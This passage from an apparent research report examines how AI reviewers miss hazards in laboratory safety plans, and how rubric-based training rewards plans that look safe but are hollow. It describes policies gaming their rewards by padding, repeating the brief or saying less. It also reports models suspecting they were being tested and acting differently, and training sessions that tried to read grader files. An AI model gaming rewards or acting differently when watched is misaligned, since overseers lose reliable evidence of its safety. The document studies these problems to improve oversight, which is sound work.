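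Reviewers also depend on whoever described the experiment. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, turned the written scenarios from LabSafety Bench into synthetic images and asked seven models whether each scene was hazardous. They also tried a short text listing the key objects in the scene, their states and their arrangement. For this comparison, the text left out labels such as "flammable". The F1 scores below combine the share of hazardous scenes a model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

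| Model | From the image | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The researchers conclude that the models have learned the safety rules but have trouble extracting the arrangement of objects from an image. The text is also easier because it contains only what matters. GPT-5 has already included the open bottle and left out the colour of the wall. A research plan is also a selective description, but the planner may not know what matters. If the plan doesn't name the steel in the vessel, even a reviewer with perfect chemical knowledge will probably miss a reaction with it.

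### How people compare

Human reviewers also miss a lot. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 open-ended questions based on real laboratory records in organic synthesis and materials science. Each requires a judgement, such as what state an experiment is in, what caused an odd result, what the risk is or what to do next. On 100 of the synthesis questions, five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9% of the available marks and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%.

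Ten people are too few to support many conclusions about chemists in general, and risks are only part of what the questions cover. But even the PhD group earned less than half the marks on questions that experts had written to be answerable from the evidence supplied, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a specialist's list of hazards is complete.

Li and colleagues also gave the models images that didn't match the experiment in the question. The average score across eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models were using the images, but they still earned about half their original score with the wrong ones. Some of that remaining score must have come from the written context and from answers that would suit many experiments. Such generic answers are a problem for capture-recapture, as the arithmetic below shows.

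### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the lake's fish.

Reviewers' lists can take the place of the two catches. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 hazards in a plan, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 hazards, or half. If B finds half of all hazards, and B's list has 10, the total is 20:

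N = (a × b) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Here a and b are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared hazards. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards, so they missed an estimated 4.

The answer changes quickly with the overlap.

| Shared hazards | Estimated total | Different hazards found | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
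| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | about 17 | 15 | about 2 |
| 9 | about 13 | 13 | less than 1 |

Luck alone can move the result by a row or two. If a plan has 20 hazards and two reviewers find 12 and 10 of them at random, they will share exactly 6 only about 35% of the time, and 5 or 7 about 48% of the time. So an estimate of 4 missing hazards is best read as "a few, possibly 7", even when nothing else has gone wrong.

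The overseer also has to make sure that both reviewers examine the whole plan. If a chemist checks only the reaction and an electrician checks only the wiring, their lists will share almost nothing and the estimate will be far too high. The reviewers must finish their lists before they talk to each other, because copying raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. Someone also has to decide whether "overheating" and "loss of cooling" are one hazard or two.

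False alarms inflate the estimate. If each reviewer in the example adds three imaginary hazards that the other doesn't list, the estimate rises from 20 to 15 × 13 / 6, or about 33. Language models can raise such false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues considered using GPT-5.2 Pro to check their images, but it called a laboratory hazardous merely because it contained a biohazard waste bin. An engineer should remove such items before anyone calculates the estimate. This takes some expertise, though less than finding the hazards.

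### When reviewers find the same easy hazards

The formula assumes that B is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not A found it. This assumption fails if some hazards are much easier to see than others, even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

Suppose two reviewers independently check a plan that has 20 hazards. Ten are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other ten are obscure, with a 10% chance each. On average, each reviewer lists 10 hazards (9 obvious and 1 obscure), and the two lists share 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 8.2. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. Together the reviewers have found about 12 hazards, so the review looks complete, but about 8 are still missing, nearly all of them obscure.

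Software engineers have met the same problem. They use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same document or code. The estimates tend to be too low, particularly when there are only a few inspectors, because some defects are harder to see than others. More inspectors help, since the overseer can then look at how many defects only one person found. A common formula for many inspectors puts the number still missing at no less than about

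f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of items that exactly one inspector found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. If six hazards appear on one list only and three appear on exactly two lists, at least about 36 / 6 = 6 are probably missing. The formula gives a minimum because hazards that are nearly invisible to everybody leave no trace in the lists.

Generic findings make the underestimate worse. Suppose A and B each add the same five standard hazards, such as slips, spills and splashes, to their lists from the original example. A now has 17, B has 15 and they share 11. The estimated total is about 23, of which they have found 21, so the number missing appears to fall from 4 to about 2, though neither reviewer has learned anything about the experiment. Before comparing lists, the overseer should remove any hazard that would appear on the list for almost any plan.

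### Do different models miss the same things?

A laboratory can cheaply ask several language models to review a plan, but the estimate of missed hazards is only useful if the models make different mistakes. Two models that each miss 30% of hazards would together miss 9% if their misses were unrelated and 30% if they were identical. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed about 30% of the unsafe factors in LABSHIELD. These averages don't show how much the two models' misses overlap, so someone would have to compare their answers item by item.

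Alt's results by task come closer to doing so. In one task, somebody asks a robot to pick up a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, so grasping it would damage the screen. Each of the six models attempted this task ten times in every setting. When they controlled the robot from a text log, which said the mug was "on the screen", 50 of the 60 attempts were unsafe, so at least five models failed at least once. Most of them took the log to mean that a real mug was standing on the monitor. With camera frames in a simulator, 30 attempts were unsafe, and the closed-weight models (from OpenAI and Anthropic) recognized that the mug was a picture.

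In another task, someone wants a candle lit, but a curtain hangs just above it. When the models answered from a photograph, 57 of 60 responses were unsafe, compared with 101 of 600 for the other ten tasks. When a text log gave the height of the curtain and the models controlled the robot step by step, 14 of 60 attempts were unsafe. Some of the 57 are open to dispute, because Alt checked a sample of 50 verdicts by the model that graded these answers and disagreed with only two, both candle answers marked unsafe.

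These are counts of unsafe actions, not of hazards the models overlooked, and two tasks are too few to give a general rate. But they show how models from different companies can fail together when they all rely on the same ambiguous phrase or lack the same measurement. Five model reviewers of the scale-up plan would have this problem, since they would all read the same plan.

Other tests also suggest that different models find the same subjects difficult. Chakraborty and colleagues tested seven models on images, and every model's errors in counting hazards were largest, or tied for largest, in scenes with cryogenic liquids such as liquid nitrogen. This may be partly because those scenes contain more hazards to miscount. In Li and colleagues' study, seven of eight models did worst on questions about processing the product after a reaction.

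Grading may share these weaknesses. In LABSHIELD, a judge based on GPT-4o gave GPT-4o's own plans an average score of 78.4%, but only 32.9% of those plans matched what the human experts would have done. For plans by trained people, the figures were 88.4% and 85.4%. A plan can differ from the experts' version and still be safe, so missed dangers don't explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues nevertheless attribute it to judges that are too lenient and overlook subtle safety violations.

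Reviewers who use different methods are less likely to miss the same hazards, and engineers have several established methods to choose from. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity to raise questions such as "what if there is less cooling?". In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the decisions that control a system and ask how each could cause harm, for instance by coming too late.

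A HAZOP of the scale-up might identify a blocked cooling pipe but miss a cooling jacket that is too small, because HAZOP looks for departures from the design and the jacket's size is part of the design. A heat balance calculation would show that the jacket is too small. The firm could have one reviewer do the HAZOP, another do the STPA, and a third work from the raw measurements without seeing the plan. Asking one model for three lists would be much less useful, because the overlap would mostly reflect how consistent that model is.

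### Estimating from planted hazards

Seeding requires only one reviewer. Someone who knows the subject plants hazards in the plan, and the overseer counts how many the reviewer finds. Programmers have long planted bugs in software for the same purpose. If a review finds 6 of 10 planted hazards, the reviewer's success rate is about 60%. If it also finds 9 real hazards, the estimated total of real hazards is 9 / 0.6 = 15, so the review has missed about 6.

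Ten planted hazards give only a rough success rate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, so the real total could be from about 10 to 34. With 60 out of 100, the range for the total narrows to between 13 and 18. Nobody could hide 100 hazards in one 750-word plan, so a laboratory would have to spread them over many plans and measure the reviewer's usual success rate. It must also record every planted hazard and remove them all before anyone carries out the work.

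Seeding can underestimate the number of missed hazards, because somebody has to think of the planted ones and they are therefore likely to be more familiar than hazards nobody has foreseen. Suppose the reviewer finds 60% of planted hazards but only 30% of unforeseen ones. The 9 real hazards found then imply a total of 30, so the review missed 21 rather than the 6 estimated from the planted hazards.

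Having a model write the planted hazards could make this worse. Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether their generated images matched the intended scenes, and kept 1,207 of 1,970. Some rejected images clearly showed the right hazard, such as torn gloves or a chemical spill, but Gemini had missed a fine detail. A laboratory that filtered its planted hazards this way would tend to keep the ones models recognize easily, and would then overrate its model reviewers.

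A reviewer may also recognize planted hazards as tests. In early versions of SayDo, models that were given a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. Even then, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the hazardous cases where they gave a single answer or plan and in 6% where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. A model reviewer could also read more carefully when a plan seems to contain a trap. The best planted hazards are probably small changes to ordinary plans, such as a different solvent or a smaller vent, mixed in with plans that have no planted hazards.

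The overseer can also use planted hazards to check whether two reviewers share blind spots. If A and B each find 6 of the same 10 planted hazards, and do so independently, they should have 3 or 4 in common. They would find exactly the same 6 by chance only once in 210 times, so that result suggests they share blind spots. The overlap between their lists of real hazards will then make the review look more complete than it is.

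### Reading a high estimate and a low one

A high estimate of missed hazards is stronger evidence than a low one. Once the overseer has removed the false alarms and confirmed that both reviewers covered the whole plan, most remaining sources of error lower the estimate: hazards that are hard for everyone to see, generic findings, shared training and planted hazards that are too easy. If the estimate is still that the review missed 8 of 20 hazards, the review was probably shallow, and the overseer can send it back without knowing any chemistry.

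An estimate of zero missed hazards could mean that the reviewers found everything or that they all missed the same things. For the scale-up, two reviewers might both list the same 13 hazards, such as splashes and spills, and leave out heat removal. The formula gives a total of 13 × 13 / 13 = 13 hazards, which implies that none were missed. Adding a third reviewer with the same background would not change that estimate.

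The estimates also count every hazard equally. A review that has found 19 of 20 hazards may still have missed the runaway reaction. Splitting the list by severity would help in principle, but a plan may have only two or three hazards that could kill someone, which is too few for either method. For those, containment that works whatever the hazard is, such as the 100-litre batches, protects the firm better than a more accurate count would.

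A laboratory should be careful about rewarding reviewers for low estimates, because two model reviewers could bring the estimated number of missing hazards to zero by learning to write the same standard list.

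## Changing the reward so that form alone earns less

Paired briefs and independent reviews can catch a hollow plan after a model has written it. A developer can also change the scoring so that training produces fewer hollow plans. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on medical answers and sometimes on biographies, code or research plans. None of these tests scored a plan's precautions against a physical hazard.

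### Criteria that count only together

*ProRubric*, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, keeps what an ordinary rubric asks for but changes how the points add up. It uses conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training, and the reward becomes

R = (Σ W_k G_k) / (Σ W_k)

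The variable k indexes the groups, W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and G_k is 1 if the answer meets all of those criteria and 0 otherwise. A criterion that penalises something counts as met when the answer avoids it.

Suppose the firm with the 1,000-litre vessel groups the pilot, monitoring and stopping rule (items 3, 4 and 5) with the two hazard items (9 and 10). Protective equipment, approvals and the incident log (1, 2 and 6) form a second group, and waste disposal and the review meeting (7 and 8) form a third. The plan for show misses items 9 and 10, so it loses its points for the first group and drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The heat plan fails only the second group, where it already had no points, so it stays at 0.7.

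| Scoring | Plan for show | Heat plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Groups {3, 4, 5, 9, 10}, {1, 2, 6} and {7, 8} | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Groups {9, 10}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 6} and {7, 8} | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| First grouping, but the verifier accepts a spill-tray calculation for items 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| First grouping, but the rubric has no items 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The third row shows that the choice of groups matters, because if the hazard items stand alone, the plan for show can still make up for missing them. Whoever forms the groups has to recognize that a pilot or a temperature reading is worth little unless it relates to the hazard, but doesn't need to know what the hazard is. The last two rows show that grouping doesn't stop a verifier from accepting the wrong hazard and has no effect on a hazard that no criterion mentions.

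Grouping also changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a policy always meets items 3, 4, 5 and 9 but gets the calculation for item 10 right in only 5% of its plans. Raising that to 25% adds 0.10 to its expected score, compared with 0.02 under the weighted sum.

ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. One medical example is delaying urgent care. In the firm's first group, a plan might earn nothing if it goes to full scale based on a pilot that could not have shown the hazard.

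The table below gives the results of training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. As described earlier, appropriateness measures whether the model makes the right decision, and coverage measures how well it meets the kind of criteria used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
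| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. The appropriateness scores in the last four rows are too close to rank, so the strict all-or-nothing rule may not be the reason for the improvement. The paper doesn't claim that it is, and notes that in all these variants no criterion earns points on its own. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, plain grouping and the single overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

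Even the best of these variants left the model about 17 points below where it started. According to the paper, the gap persists because the group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by completing another. Extra material still raises the score, and the ProRubric model's answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The firm's rubric has the same weakness. A plan that completes only the hazard group scores 0.5, and the plan for show gets the same score from the other two groups.

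Putting everything in one group would prevent this, but both of the firm's plans would then score zero, so training would favor neither. In the paper's single-group runs, in about two-thirds of the sets of answers to the same prompt, every answer received the same reward.

The edit test gives another reason for caution. Naming an item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points but ProRubric's by only 2.2, and recommending a needless medical test now lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But deleting the most important recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2.

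### Changing the list at every step

A fixed rubric is easy to game because the same shortcut earns the same credit at every step of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a new random subset of the criteria at each step. They score all the answers to one prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

They trained models on medical and science rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 steps. When no criteria were dropped from the rubrics, the stronger judge's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

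The peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so the method mostly slows the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had one training run.

Dropout would still favor the plan for show over the heat plan. Of the 252 ways to keep five of the firm's ten items, the plan for show scores higher in 126, the heat plan scores higher in 50, and they tie in 76. This agrees with the paper's analysis, which shows that dropout leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. The added noise may discourage a template that exploits a single item, but the plan for show meets eight.

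Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria all reward an incident log and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so the log would earn nothing half the time. It scored better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria instead of hiding them, as dropout does. It uses the policy's current answers to decide which criteria are no longer informative and what should replace them. Aiming the new criteria at flaws worked best, with an average gain of 3.82 points over fixed rubrics across three types of video. This goes a little further than dropout because a new criterion can cover something the original list left out, but a person or model still has to notice the flaw in the answers.

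### Attacking the rubric before training

A laboratory can look for plans that earn reward through form alone before the policy learns to write them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes an answer that earns full marks on a rubric but does the task badly. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new wording. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

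The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. When a model described possible defects without writing the bad answer, the resulting rubrics reached only 71.7%. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one of the tests, so the gain came from better criteria. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

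For the scale-up, the attacker might write a plan with all eight ordinary precautions and a spill-tray calculation. If the judge can recognize the heat-removal problem, it will report that the vessel overheats, and the rubric will gain a criterion that nobody at the firm had thought of. This is the first of these repairs that could plausibly add a missing hazard to the list. If the judge can't recognize the problem, the rubric passes as sound. The paper acknowledges that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

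A laboratory should also record which rubrics withstood the attack. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses a similar loop for medical tasks but stops after two rounds and trains on every task, including those whose rubric the attacker can still beat. This keeps the training tasks varied but leaves known loopholes, a tradeoff that looks worse for safety rubrics.

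### Requiring evidence for credit

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that a verifier's credit depended surprisingly little on whether an answer contained what the criterion required. They used a language model to edit 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion, deleting everything that criterion required and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the edit removed generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%.

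Their method scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it, and keeps the lowest of the three scores. On a criterion that requires naming a hazard, "The team will discuss scale-up risks" would get little credit because it names none.

MetaRubric also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, with a separate rubric for each version. Between training stages, it clarifies vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

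Compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The model with the largest gain went from 51.6% to 72.0%, but it reached 70.8% without MetaRubric when trained with another algorithm, Dr. GRPO. Removing the three-part evidence check lowered the score on a harder set of medical conversations by 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once.

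Training a fresh model on the final rubric from such a run recovered only 5% of the gain on the medical conversations, so a laboratory can't simply reuse that rubric. The benefit seems to depend on adjusting the rubric as the policy's mistakes change.

The method handles unlisted hazards poorly because its revisions may clarify a requirement but must preserve the original rubric's meaning. They can't add heat removal to a rubric that lacks it. This rule is useful because without it the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

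### Separating the brief from the criteria

A plan can also earn points by repeating its brief, as when the firm's brief asks for a pilot and monitoring and the rubric gives points for both. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws the research question and the grading criteria from different parts of a published paper. The question comes from the paper's goal and background, while the reference answer behind the criteria comes from its methods and experiments.

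A language model marked 3.7% of PaperGym's criteria as inferable from the question alone, compared with 31.3% in the machine-learning set that Goel and colleagues had used to train research planners. A language-model judge then compared three versions of a small model on separate research goals: one trained on PaperGym, one trained on a competing set of science rubrics, and one left untrained. It picked the PaperGym version as best in 58.1% of cases, the rival in 28.2% and the untrained model in the rest.

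Dropping the rubric and having the model imitate good examples may be simpler, but the results are mixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on sample answers in medicine raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model. In PaperGym, however, imitating the reference plans lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by about a point. Wang and colleagues think the model was copying one solution where many would work.

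PaperGym covers computer science, physics and economics, and its criteria concern the method and the experiments. The same separation would help a safety rubric because the planner would have to raise the heat problem unprompted, but it would work only for hazards that somebody had already encountered and written up. Published papers often describe what worked in more detail than what nearly went wrong, so a laboratory might get better safety criteria from accident reports.

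### Paying a critic to find one flaw

A developer can train a second model to look for errors in each answer instead of writing down every criterion. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads the answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an external validator checks whether the critic is right. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy, the model that wrote the answer, earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models learn as training continues.

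The idea follows from a simple identity. An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so the reward aims at a minimum instead of a sum:

R = min over c of s_c

where s_c is 1 if the answer meets criterion c and 0 if not. The list of criteria can be endless, because the critic only has to find one that fails. Strong points elsewhere can't make up for it.

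With RLAC, the share of stated facts that were correct in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The gains in programming were smaller, with the average score across several benchmarks rising from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran a full set of tests on each program reached 55.9.

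The critic has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it in the programming task, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy for the same reason.

A frozen critic had a different effect on biographies by a smaller model. Accuracy went up, but the number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8 per biography, below the untrained model, because the policy had learned to say less. A research planner could also learn to say less, since "Cooling will be appropriate to the scale" gives a critic much less to attack than a stated flow rate.

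The critic in the biography task could only challenge facts that appeared in the text, so it would have no false statement about heat to challenge in the plan for show. To catch an omission, a critic must be free to invent cases that the work fails to handle, as it could in the programming task. For the scale-up, such a case might be a question about the temperature an hour after the reaction starts. Somebody would have to work out that answer, whereas a computer can run a program on a new case.

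The minimum also gives every flaw the same weight. The heat plan leaves out goggles, so a critic could reduce its score to zero as easily as the score of the plan written for show. A critic of safety plans should earn much more for finding a flaw that could kill someone than for finding one that a safety officer would fix with one line.

The validator may be the weakest part. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below its starting 61.9%. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to questions about social situations, where no outside check exists, and uses a frozen copy of the model as the validator. If a laboratory did this for chemistry, a critic might correctly object that the vessel can't shed its heat but get no reward because the validator can't assess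 the objection. The critic would then learn to raise objections the validator accepts, such as missing spill trays.

A trained critic can also choose among drafts without any change to the policy. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports that critics helped an automated system select more promising ideas for machine-learning research, but the model proposing the ideas still limited the results. Similarly, a critic that can assess heat problems can pick the right plan out of fifty drafts only if at least one draft deals with heat.

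### Auditing a random sample of plans

The verifier and critic both judge text. A laboratory could also audit a small random sample of plans by simulating them, having an engineer work through them, or carrying out parts of them at a safe scale. Plans that fail would lose their reward. No rubric can list every hazard a simulation might reveal, so an audit can penalise a plan for hazards that the rubrics miss.

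Suppose auditors always notice the missing cooling and set the plan's score to zero. If the firm audits a fraction a of its plans, the expected score of the plan for show is 0.8 × (1 − a). This falls below the heat plan's 0.7 once the firm audits more than one plan in eight. If auditors notice the problem only half the time, the firm has to audit more than one plan in four.

A harsher penalty allows fewer audits only if training preserves the penalty's size. Deducting 4 points would then lower the break-even rate to one plan in forty. But the version of GRPO used in the *Rubric Dropout* runs divides by the spread of scores for the same prompt, which cancels the size of the penalty. Suppose the plans for every brief are split evenly between the two kinds, and the firm audits all the plans for the briefs it selects. On those briefs, training favors the heat plans by the same amount whether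 the others lose 1 point or 100. Audits would have to cover more than half the briefs to outweigh the unaudited ones. A laboratory that can't audit that many could give audited briefs extra weight in training, or use each failed audit to repair the rubric.

Existing audits tend to be targeted. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes checks on a training run with 147 environments, or sets of tasks. Every one to three days, automatic checks searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for problems such as attempts to read the grader's files. The team also took the three best sessions from each environment, up to 441 per round, rebuilt what the model had made, and checked what the rebuilt version did. A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score was another warning sign, because it usually meant that giving the same answer every time could earn that score.

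Top-scoring plans are a sensible place to look for caution theater, but they can't show how common it is. The laboratory needs a random sample to estimate that, and even if 30 audits find no caution theater, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

An audit can also test the verifier before any training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares verifiers with an exact measure of the true reward on constructed texts. One verifier that couldn't detect padding scored the worse of two texts higher about 21% of the time, favouring texts that cited everything over precise ones. A policy later trained on it earned near-perfect scores while its true reward fell behind. Research plans have no such exact measure, but an engineer could write twenty pairs of plans for well-understood reactions and count how often the verifier scores the dangerous plan higher.

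Simulations and small trials also miss some problems. A simulation that assumes a constant temperature would pass both of the firm's plans, and so would another run at 1 litre. Rewarding results also carries a risk. In the loan experiment described earlier, coded summaries returned when approval depended on what happened next, and a policy rewarded for passing a simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Occasional audits give it fewer chances to do so than constant ones, and a laboratory can change the simulator between rounds.

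### Keeping some tests out of training

Each of these repairs adds another test to the reward, and a policy can learn to pass that test too. For example, training on MetaRubric's paired prompts would make the overseer's paired briefs a weaker test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discovered the damage only because it kept the physicians' criteria out of the reward, and *Rubric Dropout* only because it kept out the stronger judge. If either test had been part of the reward, its score might have risen with the others.

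A laboratory could reserve some planted hazards, accident cases and paired briefs for checking finished models. It could also test on material newer than the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained on papers published up to December 2025 and tested on papers from 2026.

A hidden test becomes less reliable when a laboratory uses it to choose between versions of a policy, even if the policy never sees it. Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of a planner, each of which would handle the hazard in half of all plans, and keeps the version that does best on 20 hidden briefs. That version will score about 67% on average by luck alone. The laboratory needs a second hidden set, used only once, to get an unbiased estimate.

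Adding test items reduces this kind of error, but slowly. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) studies rewards measured on data the model can't see. In its experiments, the largest error across a set of models shrank roughly with the square root of the number of test items, so halving the error takes about four times as many items.

The larger drawback is that the policy can't learn from the hidden tests. If the firm keeps its only briefs about heat removal for testing, it will reliably detect that its planner overlooks heat, but it won't correct the problem. When cases are plentiful, the firm can train on some heat problems and hide others. Serious accidents are rare enough that a laboratory may have only two or three good cases of a given kind. It could train on those and hide a different kind of hazard, such as slow corrosion or a toxic by-product,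 to test whether the planner has learned to look for dangers that weren't in its training.
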